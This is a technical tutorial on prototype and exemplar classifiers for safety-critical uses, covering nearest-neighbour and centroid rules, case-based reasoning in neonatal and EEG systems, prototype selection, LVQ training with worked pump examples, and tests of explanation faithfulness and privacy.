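# Prototype and exemplar classifiers for safety-critical use: how to build them and how to check their explanations

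## What it means to classify by comparison with stored examples

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a tumour to a subtype, a photographed bird to a species, or a loan applicant to "likely to repay" or "likely to default". Many modern classifiers do this by passing the input through millions of learned numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the classifier chose a particular class. Prototype and exemplar classifiers compare the input with examples held in memory, so they can give a more familiar kind of reason, that the input is close to a particular stored case or to a typical one. A person can look at that case and judge how similar the two are.

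Prosigna, a breast cancer test cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, classifies tumours in this way. It measures the activity of 50 genes in a tumour sample, compares the result with stored profiles of four tumour subtypes, and assigns the subtype whose profile matches best. Wallden, Storhoff and colleagues derived the four profiles from 514 tumour samples (*Development and verification of the PAM50-based Prosigna breast cancer gene signature assay*, 2015). The test also estimates the risk that the cancer will return, so a wrong match can affect treatment.

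### Nearest neighbour and nearest average

In the basic method, the classifier turns the input into a list of numbers, measures the distance from that list to each stored point, and gives the input the label of the closest point.

Suppose a plant operator wants to sort pumps into sound and faulty using two measurements, vibration and temperature, each rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Engineers have already inspected eight pumps. The four sound ones have similar, fairly low readings. Of the four faulty ones, two run hot but barely vibrate and two vibrate heavily but stay cool, because these pumps fail in two ways. A new pump has a vibration reading of 1 and a temperature reading of 6.

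| Stored point | Vibration | Temperature | Class | Distance from the new pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 | 1 | 8 | faulty | 2.00 |
| Pump 2 | 2 | 8 | faulty | 2.24 |
| Pump 3 | 3 | 4 | sound | 2.83 |
| Pump 4 | 2 | 3 | sound | 3.16 |
| Pump 5 | 4 | 3 | sound | 4.24 |
| Pump 6 | 3 | 2 | sound | 4.47 |
| Pump 7 | 9 | 3 | faulty | 8.54 |
| Pump 8 | 8 | 1 | faulty | 8.60 |
| Average of the sound pumps | 3 | 3 | sound | 3.61 |
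| Average of the faulty pumps | 5 | 5 | faulty | 4.12 |

Each distance here is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each measurement. For pump 1, that is √((1−1)² + (6−8)²) = 2.

The nearest-neighbour rule compares the new pump with the eight real pumps. The closest is pump 1, which is faulty, so the rule classifies the new pump as faulty. The nearest-average rule stores only two points, the mean reading of each class (its centroid). The new pump is closer to the sound centroid, so this rule classifies it as sound and it goes back into service.

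The two rules disagree because the average of the faulty pumps, (5, 5), falls between the two kinds of fault, and no faulty pump has readings near it. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, in the textbook chapter *Vector space classification* (2009), explain that the nearest-average rule works well only when each class forms a roughly spherical cloud and the clouds are of similar size. Their example of a class that breaks this condition is documents about Burma, which became Myanmar in 1989, because texts from before and after the change may lie far apart. Storing one average for each kind of fault is an easy fix for the pumps, since the average of the hot pumps, (1.5, 8), is only 2.06 away from the new pump.

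Nearest neighbour has a different weakness, which is that each classification depends on a single record. If an engineer had mistakenly recorded pump 1 as sound, the new pump would be classified as sound too. The usual remedy is to take a majority vote among the k closest cases, with k often set at 3 or 5 and sometimes at 50 or more. With k = 3 and correct labels, the new pump is classified as faulty by two votes to one. With pump 1 mislabelled, the vote is two to one for sound, so in a file this small three neighbours would not correct the engineer's mistake. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) describes the option of giving closer cases more weight, but that would not help here either, because the mislabelled record is also the closest. The method needs enough correctly labelled cases around each place where a new input may fall.

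The choice of distance measure matters as much as the choice of points. Cunningham and Delany show this with a family of distances calculated by raising each coordinate difference to a power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. Straight-line distance is the case p = 2. Take the points A = (1, 1), B = (5, 1) and C = (4, 4). B is 4 away from A for every value of p, while C is 6 away for p = 1, 4.24 for p = 2 and 3.78 for p = 3. A's nearest neighbour is therefore B when p is 1 or 2, but C when p is 3. The classification of the new pump also depends on the distance measure. With p = 1, the pump is exactly 5 away from both averages, so the nearest-average rule can't classify it. If the operator instead keeps straight-line distance and rescales vibration to run from 0 to 5, the faulty average becomes the closer one, at 2.24 compared with 3.16 for the other average.

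Real tests also require a choice of distance. *Machine learning for RNA sequencing-based intrinsic subtyping of breast cancer* reproduces the original method behind Prosigna, which compares profiles by the rank order of the genes (Spearman correlation), whereas Prosigna itself uses the measured values (Pearson correlation). Anyone approving such a classifier should therefore ask why its builders chose their distance and where the stored cases came from.

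### Exemplars, prototypes and learned similarity

An exemplar is a past case that the classifier keeps in memory, such as any of the eight pumps. A prototype is a stored point that stands for many cases. It may be an average (as in the last two rows of the table), a vector adjusted during training, or a real case selected as typical.

Three families of methods build on these ideas. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding similar past ones and reusing their solutions, with revisions where necessary. Learning vector quantization gives each class one or more prototypes and moves them during training until they mark out the regions of the classes. Teuvo Kohonen introduced it in the late 1980s, and *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) surveys it. Prototype networks add a layer of prototypes to a deep neural network and train the two together.

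The boundaries between the families are loose. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use "case-based reasoning" for all of them, including nearest neighbours. Much of the difference is in how the methods obtain their stored points. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) compares methods that all choose a set of prototypes first and then apply the same nearest-prototype rule.

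Photographs don't come with meaningful measurements like the two used for pumps. Shifting a picture of a bird by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value, so the distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same species. Prototype networks therefore use an encoder (or backbone), a neural network that turns the input into a vector. The classifier measures distances in the space of all such vectors, called the latent space. Training adjusts the encoder so that inputs of the same class land close together.

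Training an encoder amounts to learning the measure of similarity. Rudin and colleagues point out that a learned distance between two inputs is equivalent to the straight-line distance between their encoded versions. If φ is the encoder, then d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖. An operator can check the distance between two pumps with a pocket calculator. The distance between two encoded photographs is also a definite number, but its size depends on everything the encoder has learned.

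Images raise a further difficulty because a new image may resemble one stored image in one respect and a different stored image in another. Rudin and colleagues compare this to a recipe for strawberry cheesecake, where the topping resembles part of a strawberry pancake recipe and the rest resembles a plain cheesecake. Part-prototypes handle such cases by each representing a piece of an input, such as a bird's beak, and the classifier adds up the evidence from several of them. The best-known network of this type is ProtoPNet. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented it as reasoning in much the way ornithologists and physicians explain their own judgments.

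### Rudin's argument for models that explain themselves

Chen and colleagues also distinguished post hoc explanations from inherently interpretable models, a distinction that recurs throughout the field. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied afterwards to a model that has no built-in explanation. A common example is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. An inherently interpretable model's explanation is meant to be part of its own computation. In the pump example, the distance to pump 1 both produces the verdict and explains it.

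The best-known argument for requiring inherent interpretability comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of ProtoPNet's designers. Her 2018 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as those in criminal justice and healthcare, should rest on interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations attached. By a black box she means a model that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed on tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where mistakes do little harm, whereas even one false negative may be too many in a high-stakes decision.

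Her first premise is that an interpretable model need not be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, she writes, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules using age, sex and number of past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

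Rudin also holds that post hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful. An explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes would itself be the model, making the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation may also match the model's outputs closely but compute them differently. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple approximation to COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use no information about race beyond what age and criminal history carry. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about newer tools such as probes, which can show that information is present inside a network without showing that the network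 uses it.

Lastly, an explanation may be accurate and still leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show the user which parts of the image the network uses as evidence, but not how it uses them.

She bases two policy proposals on these premises. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

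The argument depends mostly on the accuracy premise, which has uneven support. The support is strongest for tables of meaningful features, which most of Rudin's own cases use. To explain why accurate simple models should exist more widely, she argues that finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy (a "Rashomon set"), and that a large set probably contains an interpretable one. She says only that she suspects this happens often. For images, she could report only that prototype networks had been about as accurate as the networks they were built on. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidney allocation, found mixed results even with tabular methods. Its interpretable rules were almost as accurate as XGBoost, a strong black-box method, on the kidneys where the system was more certain. Most of the rules' extra error came from the less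 certain kidneys, which were also difficult for XGBoost.

The faithfulness premise comes close to proving that an approximation differs from its original in some cases. It doesn't show how often they differ or whether they differ in cases that matter, so both have to be measured for each method.

Rudin and her colleagues do not require interpretability for low-stakes decisions or for decisions that a person can check afterwards, such as a computer's outline of the chambers of a heart. Some writers on medicine reject the demand for explanations more broadly. Rudin and colleagues add that interpretability does not necessarily make users trust a model, since it may equally well let them see that the model does not deserve trust.

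### Questions to settle before safety-critical use

Rudin argues for models whose explanation is their actual computation. A prototype network has to be tested before it can be counted among them, because its encoder is a deep network and so a black box in her first sense. The network computes the distance to each prototype from the encoder's output, but the user receives a pair of pictures and the statement that this patch looks like that one. Rudin and colleagues accept that a person may be unable to follow the encoding step, and rely on the person to check by eye that the network has picked out the right feature. A builder therefore cannot rely on the label "interpretable" and has to establish whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the patch on display is the one that produced the score. As recently as September 2026, Lin (*Diverse by Design*) listed the lack of quantitative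 assessment among the critical limitations of prototype networks, along with prototypes that converge on redundant features. Lin proposes scores for the coverage and diversity of a network's prototypes, which are useful but do not show that the prototypes determined the classification.

A faithful explanation can still mislead if the model measures similarity differently than people do. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which reflects the equipment used rather than the patient's condition. If a prototype network did the same, it might match a new X-ray with a stored one because both carry the word. A radiologist who saw the pair would naturally compare the lungs and misunderstand why the network had matched them. Measuring this similarity gap requires human participants, but researchers often leave them out. The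 paper on the *Engram Memory Network* (2026) acknowledges that human judgments would be the ideal test of its prototypes, but uses two automatic measures of visual likeness because they were more feasible. On those measures, the network beat the best earlier method by 17% on average. This result is a reason to run a study with people, but it can't replace one.

It is also unclear whether the approach works at the size of current models. The most encouraging evidence comes from a related model, Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained. It is a language model with eight billion parameters that makes its predictions partly through human-readable concepts. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, using concepts reduced performance by a small, fixed amount that did not grow with scale. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models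 trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But concepts are not stored examples, and the number of examples can itself be a problem. ProtoPNet used ten part-prototypes for each of 200 bird species, and a patient expert could look through all 2,000. A language model chooses among many thousands of possible words and word fragments at every step, and a set of examples large enough to cover those choices could easily be too large for anyone to inspect.

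## Choosing what to store: whole cases, averages or parts

A builder can choose how many examples a classifier stores and how much of each one to keep. The simplest policy is to keep every past case whole, with its outcome, and to add new cases as they occur. Researchers in case-based reasoning have built such systems since the early 1980s.

### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) divided case-based reasoning into four steps. The system retrieves the stored cases most like the new one, reuses their solution, revises that solution if it fails, and retains whatever may help next time. They gave the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier. If the two patients share important symptoms, and not just hair colour, the earlier diagnosis is a good place to start. They cited psychological studies in which people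 solve problems similarly.

The system in *A case-based reasoning system for neonatal survival and LOS prediction* (Kermani, Zarkesh and colleagues, 2023) follows the four steps closely. It predicts whether a newborn in intensive care will survive and how long the baby will stay. To predict survival, it stores 1,346 past admissions to a Tehran hospital unit, of which 1,225 ended in survival and 121 in death. Each record has 17 variables.

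Suppose a premature baby arrives with breathing difficulties. The doctor enters the 17 values, and the program calculates the distance from this baby to every stored one:

d = √( Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the new and stored values of variable i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight, taken from a survey of 22 neonatologists. With the published weights, a stored baby who matches the new one on everything except sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) is at a distance of 0.25. One who differs only in birth weight, by half the range in the file, is at a distance of 0.13. The yes-or-no difference therefore counts nearly twice as much as a very large difference in birth weight. The neonatologists gave the two variables almost equal weights, so this imbalance comes from the rescaling rather than from their judgement. A reviewer can find it only by working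 through the formula.

The program then lists the closest records with their outcomes and a percentage similarity. Reuse is simple for a classifier, which copies the class of the best match, but a system that proposes treatments would have to adapt the old plan to the new patient. In the revision step, the doctor approves the prediction or replaces it. The baby's outcome shows whether the prediction was right, so the entry stays in a temporary table until discharge or death. An administrator then records the outcome and moves the case into the permanent file. Aamodt and Plaza had foreseen this delay. They wrote that a treatment may take months to succeed or fail, and that the stored case should be marked as unevaluated until then.

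Some systems store cases without waiting for the outcome. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe an offline diagnosis tool for African clinics that lets a clinician correct a language model's assessment and save it for reuse. The saved assessment may still be wrong, even though a clinician accepted it. The tool labels every retrieved assessment with its date and origin so that clinicians don't mistake a repeat for a second opinion. Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. If a prediction of death led a team to treat a baby less intensively and the baby died, the death would be stored as confirmation of the prediction. Ian Watson's extension of the cycle, described in *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), adds a review of whether each new case should be stored and a periodic adjustment of the index and feature weights.

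On 336 held-out records, the neonatal system was right 97.02% of the time. But 323 of those babies survived, so predicting survival for every baby would have scored 96.13%. The system predicted only 7 of the 13 deaths. In a later three-month hospital trial with 92 babies, it predicted 16 of 18 deaths with no false alarms. Kermani and colleagues also tried adding artificial records of deaths to balance the two classes. With these added, the system predicted 17 of the 18 deaths in the trial, but still only 7 of the 13 in the held-out records. The "past case" on the doctor's screen may then be artificial, so the display should distinguish artificial records from real ones.

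### Selecting a few cases from many

Although a computer can search 1,346 records in an instant, no doctor will read them all. Selection methods look for a smaller set that classifies new cases equally well. *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) describes two long-established approaches, condensing and editing. The eight pumps from the earlier example show how differently they behave.

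Condensing begins with one case and adds any case that the current selection misclassifies. Starting from pump 1 and going down the table, it keeps pumps 1, 3 and 7, which classify all eight correctly. Starting from pump 8 and going up, it keeps pumps 8, 6 and 2, which also classify all eight correctly. The selection depends on the order of the cases in the file, so the fact that a case was kept doesn't show that it is typical.

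Editing removes cases that their nearest neighbours misclassify, on the assumption that they are probably errors. With three neighbours, it removes all four faulty pumps, because each one's nearest neighbours are one faulty pump and two sound ones, so the majority labels it sound. A classifier using the remaining cases can only output "sound". Dangerous conditions are often rare and varied, as these faults are, so a builder who edits a file should check every deletion from the dangerous class.

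*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a third approach, which treats each chosen case as covering the points around it. The method looks for the set of cases with the lowest total penalty. It adds separate penalties for every point that no case of its own class covers, every point that a case of the wrong class covers, and every case it keeps.

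Two further methods aim mainly to describe the data to a person. The first, from *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015), sorts records into clusters and gives each cluster one real record as its prototype and a short list of defining features. It assumes that members of a cluster tend to share the prototype's values on the defining features and vary freely on the rest. With the settings in the paper's worked example, a member shares the prototype's value on a three-valued feature about 96% of the time if the feature is a defining one and a third of the time if it is not. The method searches for the clusters, prototypes and defining features that are jointly most probable given the records. In a set of recipes, it found a chili cluster with a "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients.

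Kim, Rudin and Shah asked 24 people to assign recipes to clusters using only the ingredients. Participants were right 85.9% of the time when they saw a prototype recipe for each cluster, and 71.3% when they saw a list of its top ingredients. They expressed no preference for the prototypes, so asking users which explanation they like would have missed the benefit. Participants did not see which ingredients the model had marked as important, so the study supports using real cases more than marking features. For classification, the model passes each record's mixture of clusters to a separate classifier. The prototypes describe that classifier's inputs but not how it uses them.

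The other method, MMD-critic, comes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. They argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and add "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Jitkrittum (2017), in lecture slides of the same title, writes the score of a set S of prototypes, chosen from n cases, as

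J(S) = (2 / n|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |S|²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ)

where i runs over all the cases, j and l run over the prototypes, and k measures closeness, from 1 for identical cases down towards 0. The first term rewards prototypes that are close to many cases. The second penalises prototypes that are close to each other. Maximising the score makes the prototypes' distribution match the data's as nearly as possible; the "MMD" of the name, maximum mean discrepancy, is the measure of the mismatch. The program adds whichever case improves the score most, then the next, up to a number that the user sets. Under certain conditions on k, this reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. ProtoDash, a successor that *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) introduced, gives the prototypes unequal weights and needs no such conditions.

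To find criticisms, the program takes each case's average closeness to all the data and subtracts its average closeness to the prototypes. It picks the cases where the difference is largest, whether positive or negative, and favours a varied set. Among photographs of dogs, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes.

In a pilot study, people had to say which of six groups an animal belonged to, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with random examples. There were only four participants and their scores varied widely, so the gap between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. Adding criticisms also slowed people down, from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes per question. Criticisms are easier to justify as an aid to safety reviewers, because they show where the stored set is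 a poor guide. The paper's nearest-prototype classifier doesn't use them, so a person has to examine them.

### An EEG interface that combines all three

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, sometimes for days. *Between patterns and predictions* (Krumm, Terziev and colleagues, 2026) presents a research interface that helps clinicians read these recordings by finding similar patients. The interface uses parts, averages and whole cases together.

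The parts are ten-second segments, which an encoder turns into vectors of 128 numbers. The encoder learned from 288,986 segments that experts had assigned to 11 states, such as wakefulness, the stages of sleep and seizures. At each training step it received two segments from one state and a third from another, and learned to place the vectors of the first two closer together and the third farther away. A new recording becomes a path, or trajectory, through the latent space. The program condenses each trajectory into 44 features. Some give the share of time spent nearest to each state, and others measure the angle to an average, such as the centroid of the healthy states. The interface shows the three patients with the most similar features, along with their trajectories and clinical reports. The clinician can open the raw signal at any point.

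Krumm and colleagues tested the encoder on three groups of patients without retraining it. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other. The AUC was 0.93 for telling normal from abnormal routine recordings, 0.83 for telling good from poor outcomes after cardiac arrest, and 0.76 after a type of brain haemorrhage. For cardiac arrest, the encoder does worse than a model built only for that condition, which reaches 0.91.

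Those figures give little evidence of whether the retrieved patients are the right ones. The closest evidence is a correlation of 0.48 between two rankings of patient pairs, one by EEG features and one by 13 items from the clinical reports. That is moderate agreement across all pairs, but it doesn't show whether a neurologist would have chosen the same top three. Krumm and colleagues say the similarity measure needs prospective validation against clinicians' judgment before any clinical use. Retrieval would also need de-identified case databases inside each institution, and approval under data protection and medical device rules.

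### What each choice costs

| | Whole cases | Averages | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | grows with every case | one point per class or cluster | many points per case |
| Speed | one comparison per case | fastest | slowest without selection |
| Privacy | reveals a full record | hides individuals in large groups | reveals a fragment |
| Ease of reading | familiar, but does not show which feature mattered | may describe an impossible case | shows a detail without its context |
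| Updating | add or delete a record | easy to add to, hard to correct | many entries to add or delete |

The cardiac arrest recordings contain 10,058,517 segments from 575 patients. At four bytes per number, the segment vectors take up about 5.1 gigabytes, the 575 patient summaries about 100 kilobytes and the 11 state averages less than 6 kilobytes. Comparing one new segment with every stored segment takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, while comparing it with the averages takes 1,408. Summaries therefore make it possible to search whole cases with little computation, but showing those cases to a clinician still requires the original signals, which take up more than 300 gigabytes for four channels at 200 readings a second.

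Privacy is the strongest objection to storing whole cases. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a prediction. An attacker who chose queries carefully could recover almost an entire training set when the records had many features. Unusual records were the most exposed, which puts minorities at particular risk. The experiments did not cover prototype classifiers, but a classifier that displays its nearest stored case also reveals training records. Storing 20 cases instead of 20,000 limits the exposure to those 20. Storing criticisms increases the risk because the method deliberately picks unusual cases.

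Averaging a small group protects its members less than it appears to. The two hot pumps average (1.5, 8), so anyone who knows that pump 1 reads (1, 8) can work out that pump 2 reads (2, 8). For tables, the surest protection is to leave out identifying details from the start. Aletheia stores symptoms, their duration, an age band and sex, with no field for a name or date of birth. Images are harder to protect. In *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) replace the features that identify a patient with artificial ones and keep the medical content. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) generates new chest X-rays as examples and warns that these must not resemble real patients too closely. An altered image is no longer the case that the classifier used, so the builder has to check that the classifier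 treats it like the original. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks through explanations and concluded that no defence works uniformly well.

Averages are also hard to interpret because they can describe impossible cases. The average newborn in the Tehran file, for example, would be partly intubated. Kim, Rudin and Shah point out that a model which treats each feature separately can produce a face whose eyes and nose could not belong to one person. The usual remedy is to store the real case nearest the average. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends using real patients because the clinician can open their records. A whole case doesn't show which features matter, so for tables, *This part looks alike this* (2025) marks the features that matter in both the new case and its prototype.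 Parts may leave out needed context. Krumm and colleagues caution that the state nearest to a ten-second segment may not be the patient's true state.

If a record turns out to be wrong, a builder who stores whole cases can simply delete it. Adding a new case to an average is easy with the old average and the number of cases, but removing a mislabelled one requires its original values, which the builder may have discarded. In learning vector quantization, training moves the stored points, so a correction means training again. Storing parts makes corrections more work, since one cardiac arrest patient contributes about 17,500 segments on average. In any of these systems, changing the encoder invalidates every stored vector, so a builder who expects to improve the encoder has to keep the original data.

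For tables of measurements, whole cases are usually the best choice, because every column has a name and a reader can compare two rows directly. For images, parts are the better choice, as in ProtoPNet, provided the display also shows the picture each part came from. Large pretrained vision models have also made it practical to store many whole images. For signals such as EEG, the classifier needs parts to locate an event and a summary of the whole recording to show how it developed.

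Text classifiers should store real passages, because the average of several encoded sentences can't be displayed as words. *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) starts with 20 averages per class and later replaces each one with the nearest real comment, a step known as projection. The comment displayed is therefore the one the classifier uses for comparison. To save computing time, the program searches only a random tenth of its more than 120,000 training comments, so a closer match may exist among the rest.

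## Training a learning vector quantization classifier

Learning vector quantization (LVQ) moves its prototypes one training case at a time, and the finished classifier is small. With two prototypes and 30 measurements per case, it consists of 60 numbers and a rule for measuring distance. In newer versions, training also adjusts the distance rule.

### Kohonen's rule and why it can be unstable

Kohonen's first version, LVQ1, takes a training input x, finds the nearest prototype w and moves it by a fraction ε of the gap between them (ε is the learning rate):

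w ← w + ε(x − w) if w and x have the same class

w ← w − ε(x − w) if they have different classes

In this example, a prototype is at (1, 1), an input is at (2, 3) and the learning rate is 0.1. The input minus the prototype is (1, 2), and a tenth of that is (0.1, 0.2). The prototype moves toward the input, to (1.1, 1.2), if their classes match, and away from it, to (0.9, 0.8), if they differ. The other prototypes don't move.

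Pulls and pushes are both stronger when the prototype is farther from the input, so each push makes the next one stronger. At this rate, each push multiplies the distance by 1.1, and ten in a row from the same input would multiply it by 2.6. The pushes stop only when another prototype becomes the nearest. Where two classes overlap, inputs from both keep pulling and pushing the prototype, which settles only because the builder lowers the rate over time. Nova and Estévez attribute these problems to the lack of a cost function, a quantity that training reduces and that would guarantee convergence. They add that LVQ1 needs good starting positions and that some prototypes never learn.

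Kohonen's later version, LVQ2.1, moves two prototypes for each input it learns from: the nearest of the right class and the nearest of a wrong one. It does this only when the input is close to the border between them. With a typical setting, the shorter of the two distances must be at least two-thirds of the longer. LVQ2.1 is still a rule of thumb without a cost function. When Nova and Estévez compared 11 LVQ variants, LVQ2.1 misclassified between 24% and 33% of cases in each of four tests, while generalised LVQ misclassified between 6% and 12%.

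### Generalised LVQ

Sato and Yamada proposed generalised LVQ (GLVQ) in 1995. They began with a cost and derived the rule from it. For each training input x, let d⁺ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the right class, w⁺, and d⁻ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class, w⁻. The cost is

E = Σ φ(μ(x)), with μ(x) = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where φ is an increasing function. The denominator is positive, so μ has the same sign as d⁺ − d⁻. That difference is negative exactly when a prototype of the right class is nearer than every prototype of a wrong class, which is also the condition for classifying x correctly. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, so a single distant input can't dominate the sum. (The gap between the two distances also measures how secure a classification is, and certificates of robustness use it.)

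To reduce the cost, training moves each prototype against the slope of E. The slope has three factors. The first is φ′(μ). The second is the effect of each distance on the ratio:

∂μ/∂d⁺ = 2d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)² and ∂μ/∂d⁻ = −2d⁺ / (d⁺ + d⁻)²

The third is the effect of moving a prototype on its squared distance, which is −2(x − w). Multiplying them gives the two updates:

w⁺ ← w⁺ + ε φ′(μ) · 4d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁺)

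w⁻ ← w⁻ − ε φ′(μ) · 4d⁺/(d⁺ + d⁻)² · (x − w⁻)

The updates are still a pull and a push, but the two distances now set their strength. Suppose an engineer opens the new pump from the earlier example, with readings (1, 6), and finds it faulty. The two class averages serve as starting prototypes. The faulty one, (5, 5), is at a squared distance of 17, and the sound one, (3, 3), is at 13. The ratio is (17 − 13)/30 = 0.13, which is positive because the classifier calls the pump sound. Let φ be the identity, so that φ′ is 1, and set the rate to 1, at least ten times the usual value, to make the movement visible. The faulty prototype moves to (4.77, 5.06) and the sound one to (3.15, 2.77). The squared distances become 15.09 and 15.04, so the pump is now almost exactly on the border, and a second step moves it to the faulty side.

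The new strengths also limit how far the wrong prototype is pushed. If the right prototype is one unit from the input and the wrong one is two units away, the wrong one moves by 0.32ε. If the wrong one is 20 units away instead, it moves by only 0.0005ε, whereas Kohonen's formula would move it by 20ε.

GLVQ can still misplace a prototype when one class is rare. Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020), in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models*, warn that the rare class's prototype is pushed away from other classes' examples more often than it is pulled towards its own, and may end up far from all the data. In safety work the rare class is often the dangerous one. The fault is easy to see in a table of measurements, because the prototype will have values that no real case has, such as a negative vibration level.

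### Learning the distance

So far every measurement counts equally. Relevance LVQ gives each one a weight and trains the weights along with the prototypes. Generalised matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) goes further and also weights pairs of measurements. Its distance is

d(x, w) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ

Here Λ is a square table with one row and one column per measurement. Relevance LVQ is the special case in which only the diagonal entries can be nonzero. Training adjusts Ω, and because Λ is built from Ω, the distance d is the squared length of Ω(x − w) and can't be negative. GMLVQ therefore passes the input and the prototypes through a linear encoder Ω and then measures ordinary distance. The builder usually rescales Λ so that its diagonal adds up to 1.

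The new pump differs from the sound average by (−2, 3) and from the faulty average by (−4, 1). Four choices of Λ give these results, with the prototypes fixed:

| Vibration weight | Temperature weight | Off-diagonal entry | Distance to sound | Distance to faulty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 8.5 | sound |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | faulty |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 | sound |
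| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 9.4 | 8.6 | faulty |

In the second row, for example, the distance to the faulty average is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. The off-diagonal entry adds twice its value times the product of the two differences. That product is −6 for the sound average and −4 for the faulty one.

Training learns these weights by minimizing the same cost function. It lowers a measurement's weight when the input differs from the correct class's prototype on that measurement, and raises it when the input differs from the wrong class's prototype. The faulty pump is far from the faulty average in vibration and far from the sound average in temperature, so training shifts weight from vibration to temperature. Starting from equal weights with a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives weights of 0.44 for vibration and 0.56 for temperature. A second step brings the vibration weight below 0.4, the point at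 which the pump's classification changes to faulty.

The gain in accuracy can be large. *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces* (Lövdal and Biehl, 2024) used a standard set of 569 breast tumours, each with 30 measurements taken from images of its cells. With one prototype per class, GLVQ reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.900. Mapping the data through a trained Ω raised this to 0.956. Using three prototypes per class without the mapping raised it only to 0.921, so on these data changing the distance helped more than adding prototypes.

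A learned distance can also help people see how the classifier works. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a builder can give Ω just two rows, so that it maps every case and prototype to a point on a two-dimensional plot. The classifier then uses exactly the distances shown on the plot. If the problem needs more than two dimensions, this restriction lowers accuracy, but the plot still shows the restricted classifier faithfully.

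### Reading a relevance matrix

Each diagonal entry of Λ is the importance, or relevance, of one measurement. With weights of 0.2 for vibration and 0.8 for temperature, a difference in temperature counts four times as much as an equal difference in vibration. Comparing the weights makes sense only if the measurements have similar spreads.

The diagonal leaves out part of the distance, though. The classifiers in the last two rows of the pump table produce opposite classifications, but a bar chart of relevances would look identical for both because they have the same diagonal. Explaining an individual decision therefore requires the whole matrix.

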